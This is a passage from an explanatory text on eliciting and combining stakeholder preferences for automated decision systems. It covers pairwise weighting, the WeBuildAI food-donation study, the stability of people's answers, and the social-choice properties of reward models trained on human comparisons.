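A weight means little without the range of the scores it applies to. Suppose distance has a weight of 0.1 in deciding who gets a donated organ, and a patient next door to the donor scores 1. If the score falls evenly to 0 at 500 miles, being 100 miles closer is worth 0.02 points. If it falls evenly to 0 at 2,000 miles, the same 100 miles are worth 0.005. A participant who hasn't seen the range can't know how much they are asking for each mile to count. Letting people try their weights on a few cases before they commit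 to them also helps.

### Comparing goals two at a time

The analytic hierarchy process, which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed, breaks the task of setting weights into small questions. The participant sees two goals at a time and says how many times as important one is as the other. American transplant officials have used it to ask people how lungs should be allocated.

Suppose a participant considers three goals: helping the most urgent patients, giving priority by age, and keeping the distance from the donor short. They judge urgency to be twice as important as age and six times as important as distance, and age to be three times as important as distance. The organiser enters each answer and its reciprocal in a table.

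| | Urgency | Age | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Age | 1/2 | 1 | 3 |
| Distance | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1 |

To get the weights, multiply the three numbers in each row and take the cube root. This gives 2.29 for urgency, 1.14 for age and 0.38 for distance. Dividing each by their total gives weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. (With three goals, the result is the same as that of the eigenvector calculation the method normally uses.)

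The participant's answers fit together perfectly. If urgency is 2 times as important as age, and age is 3 times as important as distance, urgency must be 6 times as important as distance. The third question was therefore unnecessary for finding the weights, but it provides a check. The usual measure of inconsistency is

(λ − n) / (n − 1)

where n is the number of goals and λ is the table's largest eigenvalue, which equals n when the answers agree and rises as they conflict. The next table keeps the other two answers the same and changes the comparison of urgency with distance.

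| Importance of urgency relative to distance | Weight on urgency | Weight on age | Weight on distance | Inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 times | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 2 times | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Half | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.36 |

In the last row, the participant's answers are circular, placing urgency above age, age above distance, and distance above urgency. The resulting weights are nearly equal, so an organiser who looked only at them might mistake a confused participant for one with balanced views.

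Even the milder inconsistency can change who gets an organ. Suppose patient X scores 0.9 for urgency, 0.2 for age and 0.3 for distance, and patient Y scores 0.6, 0.5 and 0.6. With the original weights, X wins by 0.63 to 0.57. With the weights in the second row, Y wins by 0.57 to 0.56. The organiser should show the participant the three answers and ask which one to revise, because the formula will otherwise produce a compromise that the participant never chose.

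The method suits a short list of clearly defined goals. Comparing every pair of n goals takes n(n − 1)/2 questions, which is 3 for three goals and 28 for eight, but 136 for a list of 17 like the one for buying a tank. The method also has the same problem with ranges as direct weights, and a participant can pass the consistency check without understanding the goals.

### Choosing among predicted results

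Participants can also look at predictions of what each version of a system would do overall, such as how many patients the medical van would treat in each district. They can choose one version directly, as when picking from a Pareto front, or a computer can fit weights to a series of such choices. *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (2023) applied a related approach to the COVID-19 pandemic, using real British data and asking people recruited online about rival policies for deciding which patients to treat first.

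Having people compare the predicted results of a few options is probably the best method for a final decision, because they judge the results themselves instead of guessing what a set of weights would produce. However, it depends on the quality of the predictions and on who picks the options, since people can compare only a few at once.

### Talking before answering

In deliberation, participants hear evidence, question experts and argue with each other before they decide. The result may not require any computation, since a group can write a recommendation, such as "no district should go more than two days without a visit", that a developer can use as a constraint. Deliberation suits early decisions about which goals to include and which limits to set, and it lets people say that the organisers have asked the wrong question.

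Deliberation may help when people's values conflict. According to *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, few papers on participatory machine learning deal with such conflicts, and systems may need ways for people to debate and reconcile them. But deliberation is slow, and confident speakers can sway a group. Organisers can ask participants to answer the same few questions about specific cases privately before and after the discussion, then ask those who changed their answers why.

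*From Preference Elicitation to Participatory ML* (Feffer, Skirpan and colleagues, 2023) examines the move from structured questions to participatory design and proposes ten criteria for judging how far people without technical training take part. Revel and Pénigaud compare AI-assisted elicitation to opinion polling and argue that the setting shapes people's preferences, so methods seldom capture them objectively. They recommend using such tools to look for possible agreement and warn against using them to make binding decisions. This warning is a good reason not to bind an owner to whatever a model infers from a questionnaire, but the owner can still promise to follow a decision that participants have seen and confirmed.

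### Food donations in Pittsburgh

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) combined several methods in a year-long project with 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh. Shops and caterers call the charity when they have surplus food. A dispatcher chooses an organisation to receive it, such as a food pantry or a shelter, and a volunteer drives it there. On a busy day each dispatcher handled more than 100 donations and often chose whatever was convenient. As a result, 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. The charity wanted software that would share food more fairly, but sending it to needier places could mean longer drives.

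The project had 23 participants: three staff members, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple who took part together as one) and six people from donor organisations. The factors for the software to consider came from earlier interviews and included travel time, the number of clients an organisation served, poverty and income in the area, access to fresh food, and how recently and how often the organisation had received donations. The researchers left out addresses and types of organisation because these might have hinted at the clients' race or gender and biased the answers.

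Each participant first spent an hour choosing one imaginary recipient from each of 40 to 50 pairs, and a computer fitted a model to their choices. Fifteen participants then wrote their own scoring rules and tried them on a few pairs. Thirteen participants then judged another 50 to 100 pairs so that the computer could update their fitted models. Finally, the fifteen who had written rules compared their two models on cases where the models disagreed, without knowing which was which. Ten chose the fitted model and five chose their own rules. This doesn't show that fitted models are better in general, because many of the ten had built their fitted model last, so it reflected their latest thinking.

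The methods also brought out different priorities in the same person. One staff member favoured poorer areas when she wrote rules, but paid more attention to travel time when she compared pairs, because the comparisons reminded her of her daily work. She kept the fitted model, saying travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice. A volunteer who had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones realised while writing rules that size shouldn't matter. The director of a shelter and food pantry kept his own rules although they matched only 76% of his answers to new pairs, compared with 90% for the fitted model. He thought allocation should follow principles and didn't trust his own case-by-case choices.

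For each donation, every participant's model ranks all the organisations that could take it, and the ranking counts as that person's vote. The votes are combined with the Borda rule. If there are m organisations, the one in position k gets

m − k points

and the one with the most points comes first. All but one of the participants who discussed the question thought that some groups should count for more than others. Averaging their suggestions gave the staff 46% of the votes, recipients 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%.

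Suppose the choice is between a nearby pantry in a well-off area, a distant one in a poor area, and one in between, and that everyone within a group agrees.

| Group | Votes | First choice (2 points) | Second choice (1 point) | Third choice (0 points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46 | Nearby | In between | Distant |
| Recipients | 24 | Distant | In between | Nearby |
| Volunteers | 19 | In between | Distant | Nearby |
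| Donors | 11 | In between | Nearby | Distant |

The pantry in between gets 130 points, the nearby one 103 and the distant one 67, so the staff don't get their first choice despite holding almost half the votes. But only three people shared the staff's votes, so each had about five times the influence of a participant from a recipient organisation and eight times that of a donor. Bachmann and colleagues, who don't count a system's owner as a stakeholder, would presumably object. The participants themselves, however, wanted the staff to have the most say, because the staff ran the service and knew it best.

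The software shows a dispatcher the 12 highest-scoring organisations and how each group ranked them, and the dispatcher makes the final choice. The researchers tested it on 1,760 past donations from five months of 2018, comparing its top recommendations with the dispatchers' actual decisions.

| Measure | Dispatchers | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between organisations (Gini index, where 0 is perfect equality and 100 means one gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
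| Share of donations going to the half of organisations that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The software shared food more equally and sent more of it to poor areas, yet the typical trip was shorter. The charity apparently had room to improve on both goals at once, perhaps because dispatchers tended to remember organisations they had used recently, while the software chose from all 380.

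This also makes it hard to say how much participation contributed. The researchers didn't compare the software with a version that used only the staff's models or one a developer had designed alone, and either might have outperformed a busy dispatcher. Choosing organisations at random gave a Gini index of 32, so an even spread is easy to achieve if nothing else matters. The test was also a simulation, so it couldn't show whether volunteers would accept the new trips or whether dispatchers would follow the recommendations.

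The clearest benefit may have been what people learned about each other. Staff had assumed that volunteers cared mainly about short drives, but many gave similar weight to recipients' needs. Participants generally considered the process fair, and about a third said they felt more positive about the charity. But one volunteer trusted it less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty and access to food.

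The sample was small and self-selected. All but one of the participants were white, and none took part as clients who ate the food. The charity had no contact details for the clients, so staff from the recipient organisations spoke for them. The participants also agreed on the basic principle that needier places should come first. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a more divided group might need public deliberation as well as a vote.

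### Putting a developer's choices to the public

Choosing weights is only part of designing a system. Simson, Draxler and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Harmful Data Practices by using Participatory Input*, asked the public about eight decisions that developers usually make alone. Their example was a model that predicts whether an American on a low income has public health coverage, so that an agency could direct information to those who don't. Four decisions concerned the model:

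- which of nine racial and ethnic groups to include in the training data
- whether the model could use race and sex
- whether to sort incomes into bands
- whether to use a simple model or a more complex one

Together these allow 16,352 models. The other four decisions concern how to test the model, and bring the number of combinations to 784,896.

The researchers recruited 517 people from around the world, mostly through a website that runs music experiments. Participants first tried to guess which pieces of music AI had generated, then read a short explanation of each decision and chose an option. They could also skip a question, say that they didn't understand it or suggest another option. For each question, fewer than 10% said they didn't understand it, though many people skipped some questions. The researchers had reduced the choice of model to a trade-off between performance and interpretability,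 because explaining particular types of model took too long.

Agreement varied widely by question. About half of the participants chose to include every group, one of 511 possible combinations, but participants split almost evenly between two ways of measuring fairness across racial groups. One compared the share of covered people whom the model correctly identified, and the other compared the share of people labelled as covered who really were. The choice could matter to people without coverage, because a model that wrongly labels them as covered may cause them to miss the information.

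The most popular choices for testing the model were to use data from the whole population and to keep minority groups separate. Researchers often don't keep these groups separate. Simson and colleagues cite a review in which 53 of 59 studies using a well-known criminal justice dataset reduced race to two groups by dropping or merging the others. When Simson and colleagues trained all 16,352 models, the public's favourite was close to the Pareto front for accuracy and fairness.

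Alarmingly, the second most popular choice of training data was to include only white people. Simson and colleagues suspect that the question's introduction may have influenced this, but they can't be sure. Participants were also somewhat more likely to include a group if they belonged to it, so the results depend partly on who is surveyed. The researchers suggest letting the public rule out options and leaving developers to choose among the rest. This would work well for ruling out harmful shortcuts, but the system's owner would also need to exclude illegal or clearly discriminatory options before asking the public.

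The system was hypothetical, so the participants had no personal stake in it, and nobody tested whether they understood the questions. The study does show that ordinary people will give useful answers about some technical decisions if someone explains the consequences. It gives less reason to trust their answers on a choice like the fairness measure, where an even split could reflect real disagreement or widespread guessing.

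### How much answers change

Boerstler and colleagues repeatedly asked people which of two patients should get a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks, changing only the order in which the patients and facts appeared. In the larger of their two studies, 52 people answered enough questions to be included. When nearly everyone agreed on a pair, individuals gave their own less common answer at most 1% of the time, compared with 12% to 14% for three controversial pairs. Only five people answered every repeated pair the same way each time.

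A rate of 14% is larger than it sounds, because this measure can't exceed 50%. Someone who tossed a coin for all 20 repetitions of a pair would score about 41% on average. People were mostly expressing real preferences, but with a good deal of noise.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the changed answers. On the controversial pairs, people took longer when they gave their less common answer, for example 13.7 seconds on average instead of 9.1. Answers changed most when a person's own weights gave the two patients similar scores, which suggests that the choices were close calls. This is a problem for active learning, in which software chooses each question based on earlier answers so that it can ask fewer. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) urges caution about the technique. Close calls are the most informative questions about where someone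 draws the line, but people answer them least reliably.

The researchers also fitted a separate model to each session. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs, compared with 73% for models of different people. When the researchers simulated participants who followed fixed rules perfectly, models of the same participant still agreed on only 89% of pairs. Imperfect model fitting could therefore account for more than half of the apparent change between a person's sessions. For this reason, the small gap between 80% and 73% does not show that people agree with themselves only slightly more than with strangers.

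A larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), found similar rates. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, answers changed 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and more often for pairs with more trade-offs. Models were worse at predicting people whose answers and apparent reasoning shifted, with error rates 5% to 16% higher than for stable participants, and the models' errors grew over time. Two-thirds of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks dropped out before a third session. Those who stayed were probably more conscientious than average, so a typical one-off survey may contain more noise.

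Keswani and colleagues found that people's choices changed for different reasons. Some people came to rely on fewer facts as the sessions went on, while others seemed to vary at random. A model should ignore changes caused by tiredness but adapt when someone has reconsidered. It can't reliably distinguish the two from choices alone, because a person who stops considering a patient's drinking may have decided it is morally irrelevant or may just want to finish the survey.

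There is less evidence about the effects of wording than about the effects of time. Simson and colleagues showed a random subset of participants the size of each racial group, which made almost no difference to the groups they included. The wording of the introduction may have caused the white-only answers, but the study didn't test another version. The evidence on method is also only suggestive, because it comes from a few people in Pittsburgh. The effects of wording and method are easy to test, however, and an organiser shouldn't assume that they are absent.

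### Checking answers and responding to problems

The simplest check on people's answers is to repeat some questions. Repeating six pairs takes up a tenth of a 60-question session, and the organiser should swap the patients' positions so that people don't answer from memory. If someone gives their less common answer to a pair 14% of the time, two answers to that pair will differ about 24% of the time (2 × 0.14 × 0.86). Some of the repeats should come on a different day, to catch changes of mood as well as slips. Organisers can also give a randomly chosen half of the participants a different wording, or ask a few people to use a second method.

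Another check is to hold back some of a participant's answers when fitting a model, then see how well the model predicts them. The two checks work best together. If someone gives their usual answer to hard pairs 86% of the time, even a perfect model of their usual views will be right only 86% of the time on those pairs. A score of 80% would then be quite good, but it would be poor on easy pairs, so organisers should report the scores for hard and easy pairs separately.

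The right response depends on the pattern.

| What the organiser finds | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Answers change only on close cases | The person has no strong preference | Record a tie instead of forcing a choice |
| Answers change even on easy cases | Tiredness or a confusing question | Shorten the session or rewrite the question, then ask again |
| Answers move steadily in one direction | Reflection, or a growing habit of using shortcuts | Ask for reasons, and use the new view if the person confirms it |
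| Different wordings give different results | The wording is influencing people | Treat the question as undecided and discuss it using both wordings |
| Different methods give different weights | Each method draws attention to different things | Show the person the cases where the weights disagree |

Recording a tie doesn't settle what the system should do. Boerstler and colleagues point out that even if a participant is indifferent between two kidney patients, the patients still care who is chosen. The group could agree beforehand to use a further criterion, such as time on the waiting list, or to draw lots. The choice shouldn't depend on the third decimal place of a fitted weight.

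Before spending much effort on unstable answers, an organiser can check whether they matter by running the system with the weights from each session. If nearly all the decisions stay the same, the instability is harmless. If many change, the organiser should show participants both versions of those decisions and ask which they prefer. The organiser can then ask everyone to confirm their final weights, and repeat the exercise after a year or so. Lee and colleagues planned to explore letting participants update their models at any time.

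These checks can establish, within limits, what each person wants, but they can't resolve disagreements, such as one between a food charity's staff and its volunteers about how far to drive. Averaging the answers of people who disagree may produce an objective that none of them would choose.

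## Combining answers that disagree

Suppose five stakeholders say what share of a company's interviews should go to applicants with unusual careers, and they answer 10%, 10%, 10%, 20% and 50%. The mean is 20% and the median is 10%. The person who wants 50% pulls the mean up, which seems right if that person has the most at stake. The median gives the majority what it asked for, and would do so even if the last answer were 90%. Choosing between them is a moral decision about whether strong or unusual wishes should count for more.

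How to combine answers also depends on why people disagree. When five engineers estimate the weight of a bridge, their answers differ because some of them are wrong, and averaging tends to cancel the errors. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, point out that the standard way of training on human comparisons suits problems like this, where everyone is trying to find the same correct answer. But people who disagree about fairness may all be reporting their own values correctly, in which case averaging has no errors to cancel and only determines how much each person gets of what they want.

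### Majorities that run in circles

A group could vote instead of averaging. Suppose a hospital is choosing an objective for software that fills places on a care programme. The software could favour the patients in greatest need, those who would benefit most, or those who have waited longest. Patients, doctors and local taxpayers each have a third of the votes.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
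|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | Need | Benefit | Waiting |
| Doctors | Benefit | Waiting | Need |
| Taxpayers | Waiting | Need | Benefit |

Two of the three groups rank need above benefit, two rank benefit above waiting, and two rank waiting above need. Every objective loses to another, so majority preference doesn't identify a winner. This is a Condorcet cycle, and it gives power to whoever sets the order of the votes. If the hospital first puts need against benefit, need wins and then loses to waiting. If it first puts benefit against waiting, benefit wins and then loses to need.

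In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule can completely avoid this kind of trouble. His theorem covers any rule that turns every possible set of individual rankings into one consistent group ranking. With at least three options and a finite number of voters, at least two, no such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- Unanimity: if everyone ranks A above B, the group ranking does too.
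- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of A and B depends only on how people rank those two, wherever they put C.
- No dictator: there is no single person whose preferences always become the group's.

Groups can still make meaningful decisions despite Arrow's theorem. Stakeholders can accept a rule that breaks independence, which is often the easiest condition to give up. They can also avoid the problem if their views have enough structure. For example, when the question is a single number, such as the share of interviews, and everyone prefers results closer to their own ideal, majority voting is consistent and picks the median ideal. The theorem also covers only rules based on rankings, so it doesn't exclude rules that use the strength of people's preferences.

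John Harsanyi's theorem of 1955 covers some of those rules. It assumes that each person, and the group as a whole, ranks uncertain prospects in line with von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and that the group is indifferent between two prospects whenever every member is. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of its members' utilities:

U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, use this result to justify considering only weighted sums. But the result doesn't determine the weights. Multiplying one person's utilities by ten doesn't change that person's choices, but it gives them ten times the influence on the total. "Equal weights" therefore means little until someone decides how to compare one person's gains with another's.

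A group can also reject Harsanyi's assumptions. If two patients have equal claims to one place, a weighted sum with equal weights treats giving it to the first patient as just as good as tossing a coin. Many people think the coin is fairer. That view isn't irrational, but they can't express it in a weighted sum of what each patient receives.

### What training does with disagreement

Developers who train a language model on human comparisons usually pool the answers of many raters and fit one reward model. They may never discuss how to combine conflicting views, but the fitting does it anyway. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that it follows the Borda rule, which the Pittsburgh food charity adopted deliberately. Their proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, and a reward model that can give each answer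 any score. The reward model then ranks answers by

B(a) = average, over the other answers b, of P(a preferred to b)

Suppose five raters compare three answers, A, B and C, where C is a slightly worse paraphrase of B. Three prefer A to B and B to C, while two prefer B to C and C to A.

| Answer | Preferred to the others, on average | Majority contests won |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 2 |
| B | 70% | 1 |
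| C | 20% | 0 |

The reward model puts B first, although 60% of raters prefer A to B. When fitted to these numbers, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A. Adding C, a near-copy of B, to the data changed the winner from A to B, although nobody changed their mind about A or B.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that a language model often produces many such copies of an answer, so the rewards can depend on how many copies of each answer happen to be in the sample. They also note that many developers take a majority vote on each pair before training and discard the minority's labels as noise. This replaces the Borda rule with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by the number of majority contests they win. A would then come first, so this data-cleaning step decides which group gets its preferred answer.

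An advantage of the Borda rule is that it favours answers most people find acceptable over ones that divide them, which may suit a hospital leaflet. The usual criticism, which Halpern and colleagues repeat, is that it can favour bland answers over distinctive ones.

A more serious problem is that comparisons record which answer people prefer but not how much they prefer it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point of benefit from reading about it and 20% gain 20 points. Users gain 3.2 points on average, but 80% of the comparisons favor answers that omit the grant, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

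Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from pooled comparisons, even with unlimited data. The two rankings do agree if people's disagreements follow the same pattern for every answer, but that is unlikely when some answers matter enormously to a few users. Averaging benefits could also let a small group with extreme preferences dominate.

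### Reversing a unanimous preference

Social choice theory studies such rules by stating conditions, or axioms, that a good rule should meet. Ge and colleagues tested whether training a reward model on comparisons satisfies two of these axioms. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers answer A to answer B, A gets the higher reward. Pairwise majority consistency requires the reward model to rank every pair of answers as the majority does, provided the majority preferences don't form a cycle and the model can represent the resulting ranking.

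They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features, and proved that training can then break both axioms, with the Bradley–Terry loss or any of a wide range of alternatives. Breaking the majority axiom is unsurprising, since the Borda rule also breaks it. But the Borda rule never overrules a unanimous preference, so breaking the unanimity axiom results from restricting the reward to a weighted sum.

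Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain how this can happen. Suppose a rater cares a great deal about accuracy and slightly prefers longer answers. One of three answers is much longer than the other two. Of those two, one is slightly shorter but slightly more accurate, and the rater prefers it. If the weights are limited in size, training does best by putting nearly all the weight on length, because length accounts for the biggest differences in the data. The reward then favours the less accurate of the two short answers. Even if no one imposes a limit, training keeps the weights small when raters disagree, because any large difference in reward contradicts some of them.

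These proofs show that a reversal can happen, but not how often. Unanimity is also rare when there are many raters. Hollender and Kraiczy think the problem matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, as when one model judges another's answers by a constitution. An answer that is both less helpful and more harmful than another could then earn a higher reward.

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that two more flexible kinds of reward model, polynomials of any fixed degree and simple neural networks of fixed width with bounded parameters, can still contradict unanimous preferences. They also show that changing the data can help. Under some further assumptions, a weighted sum respects unanimity if the comparisons equally cover every direction in which answers can differ and the differences are all the same size, though it may still overrule majorities. Real data won't meet these conditions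 exactly, but the result suggests that the choice of which pairs to show raters deserves as much scrutiny as the choice of raters.

Other researchers have changed the rule. Ge and colleagues' method builds a ranking from the top down. It fills each place with the answer that wins the most majority contests, choosing only among answers that break no unanimous preference and keep the ranking one that a weighted sum can produce. The method meets both axioms, but it assumes that a weighted sum can describe each rater's ranking.

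Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, drop that assumption. They let each answer's reward depart from the weighted sum and find the smallest total adjustment that satisfies the axioms. If the majority preferences form a cycle, the method ignores some of them but never a unanimous preference. The adjustments apply only to answers already in the data, so a developer must score new answers with the weighted sum alone. They therefore also developed a version that penalises the weighted sum for each violation. On a real dataset that recorded who gave each answer, this version broke the axioms 16% less often than standard training. This modest improvement suggests that a weighted sum of fixed features is often too simple to represent what a group wants.

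### How far the result can fall below the best average

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how much average benefit people can lose when a developer trains on their comparisons. Each person's benefit from an answer lies between 0 and 1, and they choose between answers at random according to their own Bradley–Terry model, with the difference in benefit multiplied by a number, β. The larger β is, the more reliably people choose the answer that is better for them. At β = 5, someone who gets a benefit of 1 from one answer and 0 from another picks the better one 99.3% of the time. The measure of failure is the distortion:

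distortion = best possible average benefit / average benefit achieved

A distortion of 2 means that people get half of what they could have had. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

At β = 5 this is 2.53. To see why some loss is unavoidable, suppose a fifth of users get a benefit of 1 from answer A and nothing from any other answer. The rest get nothing from A and 0.1 from each of the others. The small group's strong preference almost exactly balances the large group's weak one, so A wins about half of its comparisons. The data look like coin tosses, although A gives an average benefit of 0.20 and every other answer gives 0.08.

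Standard training does worse than the best possible method. If nothing keeps the model near its starting point, its worst-case distortion is greater than D, at least about β when β is large, and at most D². At β = 5, the upper limit is 6.4, so people are guaranteed only about 16% of the best average.

Developers normally limit how far the model can move, and this can make the distortion much worse. Suppose raters mostly compared A and B with a popular answer, C, that the starting model almost never gives. The reward model learns how A and B do against C, but little about how they compare with each other. The limit prevents the trained model from giving C very often, so it has to choose between A and B based on poor information. In cases like this, the distortion can grow exponentially with β. If developers select the pairs in certain uneven ways, the distortion has no upper bound.

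An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves a distortion of D whether or not there is such a limit. It trains the model, without fitting a reward, to get at least half the votes on average against any other model that the limit allows, choosing among answers at random if needed. In the hospital's cycle, it would choose each objective a third of the time. That might be acceptable for a chatbot's answers, but a hospital would probably want to keep to one objective.

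These are worst cases, so they don't estimate how today's chatbots perform. They still give a reason to ask each person several questions and record who gave which answer. The impossibility proof for all methods relies on each person making only one comparison. A method that can link several answers from the same person may be able to detect a minority with strong preferences.

### Protecting the people who would lose

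*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) argues that developers should use social choice methods to decide who gives feedback, what form it takes and how to combine it. The results above support this, since training already applies a voting rule and developers would do better to choose one knowingly. They can use social choice theory to see what they give up with each rule, though it can't settle which rule is right.

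One option is to train for the group that does worst. A developer fits a separate reward model for each group and trains the language model to raise the lowest average score among the groups. This protects minorities whose preferences the majority would outweigh in standard training, but the result depends on what the scores measure. If they measure how much each group gains from reading about the Pell Grant, well-off students have the lowest score because they lose 1 point, so training leaves the information out. If they instead measure how well each group is doing overall, and low-income students start at 30 and well-off students at 80, the information raises the lowest score from 30 to 50, so training includes it. A promise to protect the worst-off is therefore ambiguous unless the developer specifies what the scores measure.

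Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to maximise total benefit while limiting the harm to any person or group. The most extreme version protects the worst-off person as far as possible. A milder limit, such as allowing nobody to lose more than 2 points, would let the chatbot mention the grant. Stakeholders would probably find such a limit easier to discuss than a set of weights.

Developers can also record disagreement instead of averaging it away. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model that gives each answer a range of possible scores. Some raters in their dataset had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, but the training data didn't label which standard each rater had used. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, a standard reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. When the researchers judged each answer by the bottom of its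 range, the rate fell to 13%, while accuracy at recognising helpful answers fell only from 68% to 66%. Using the bottom of the range suits safety, where one group's strong objection is a good reason to hold back. It would be a bad rule for the Pell Grant, since it could let mild annoyance block something valuable.

### Answers meant to sway the result

People who know the rule may not answer honestly. In the example with five raters, the three who prefer A lose to B under the Borda rule. If two of them claim to prefer C to B, B's average falls from 70% to 50%, and A wins with 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that training on comparisons inherits this weakness. Averages can also be manipulated. The stakeholder who wants half of the interviews to go to unusual applicants can raise the mean from 20% to 28% by answering 90%, but the median stays at 10%.

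A rule is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adapts this definition to raters. Answering according to their true preferences must give them, on average, at least as good a trained model as answering according to false ones. A looser version, approximate strategyproofness, allows a small gain from lying. According to Wojtowicz and colleagues, the paper's method takes the median of models fitted to the raters' answers and is approximately strategyproof.

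Wojtowicz and colleagues study two rules that are fully strategyproof in their model. In the first, people vote separately on each choice the system will face. They gain nothing by exaggerating, because only the direction of each vote counts. But the rule also ignores how strongly people feel, so the Pell Grant would lose again. In the second, a random dictatorship, the organiser picks one participant by lottery and follows that person's preferences. A single model can reproduce the lottery's average effects, so that each participant has an equal influence. However, the rule handles compromise poorly. If half of the town's residents want the medical van in the north all day and half want it in the south, a random dictator will never choose to visit both.

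The risk of manipulation depends on what participants have at stake. Paid raters who compare chatbot answers have little reason to lie, but couriers who help set their own platform's pay formula have a strong one. Organisers should check for manipulation most carefully when the outcome matters most to participants.

### Letting people choose how much equality counts

In the methods so far, people supply preferences about the results, but someone else chooses the overall objective. In *Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation*, Shirali, Finocchiaro and Abebe (2024) let people influence the objective itself. They study the division of goods, where a designer would normally ask how much each person values each item and then maximise the total benefit. This approach doesn't account for people who also care about how others fare.

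Their framework starts with a set of possible objectives, such as a person's own benefit and the inequality they see around them. Each person says how much each objective matters to them, which gives a personal value, v. The designer then maximises the sum of these values instead of the sum of the benefits, u. In the main application, a person's value is

v = u − α × (how far others are ahead) − β × (how far others are behind)

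Both gaps are averages over everyone else, with a zero for anyone to whom the gap doesn't apply. Here α is how much the person minds being behind, and β is how much they mind being ahead. (This β has nothing to do with the one in the model of comparisons.)

Let x* be the division that the standard approach chooses, and x′ the one that the participatory approach chooses. Three measures compare them:

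- Loss = total benefit under x* − total benefit under x′
- Gain = total personal value under x′ − total personal value under x*
- Individual trade-off = the largest ratio, for any one person, of their benefit under x* to their benefit under x′

Suppose Ana and Ben can share a good that is worth 10 to Ana and 8 to Ben. Both have α = 0.3 and β = 0.2. The standard approach gives everything to Ana. Her personal value is 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 8, and Ben's is 0 − 0.3 × 10 = −3, so the total is 5.

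Moving a small share, s, of the good from Ana to Ben lowers the total benefit by 2s, because Ben values the good less. It also shrinks the gap between their benefits by 18s. Each point of that reduction is worth 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, for a gain of 9s. The gain exceeds the loss, so the move is worth making until their benefits are equal, when Ana has 44.4% of the good and Ben has 55.6%.

| | Standard | Participatory |
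|---|---|---|
| Ana's benefit | 10 | 4.44 |
| Ben's benefit | 0 | 4.44 |
| Total benefit | 10 | 8.89 |
| Total personal value | 5 | 8.89 |

The loss is 1.11 and the gain is 3.89. Ana's benefit falls by more than half, an individual trade-off of 2.25.

The participatory approach looks good here because Ben values the good almost as much as Ana does. The balance changes as his valuation falls.

| Value of the good to Ben | Loss | Gain |
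|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | 0.05 | 4.95 |
| 8 | 1.11 | 3.89 |
| 5 | 3.33 | 1.67 |
| 3.4 | 4.93 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |

At 3.4, almost half of the total benefit disappears for a gain that Ana and Ben would barely notice. Below 3.33, they would lose more from equality than it is worth to them, so Ana keeps everything. A group that uses this method should see both the loss and the gain before it accepts the result.

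Shirali and colleagues prove limits on the loss. For two people, if Ana is the better-off under the standard approach,

loss ≤ c × (value to Ana of the goods she values more than Ben does)

c = 2(β_Ana + α_Ben) / (1 + β_Ana + α_Ben)

In the example, c is two-thirds, but it would be less than a tenth if Ana and Ben were a tenth as averse to inequality. The loss also can't exceed the total difference between their valuations of the goods. If their valuations are independent and well spread out, the expected loss grows only with the square of their aversion to inequality.

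The limit on the loss doesn't get worse as more people join. In a large group where everyone has α = 0.3 and β = 0.2, the loss is still at most two-thirds of the standard total. By contrast, Shirali and colleagues cite earlier work in which a fairness rule imposed by the designer can destroy nearly all of the total benefit as the group grows. The gain can be many times the loss, for example when several people value the goods almost equally but the standard approach gives everything to one of them. That person can lose a lot, however. In the worst case, someone in a group of n people keeps only about 1/n of their former benefit.

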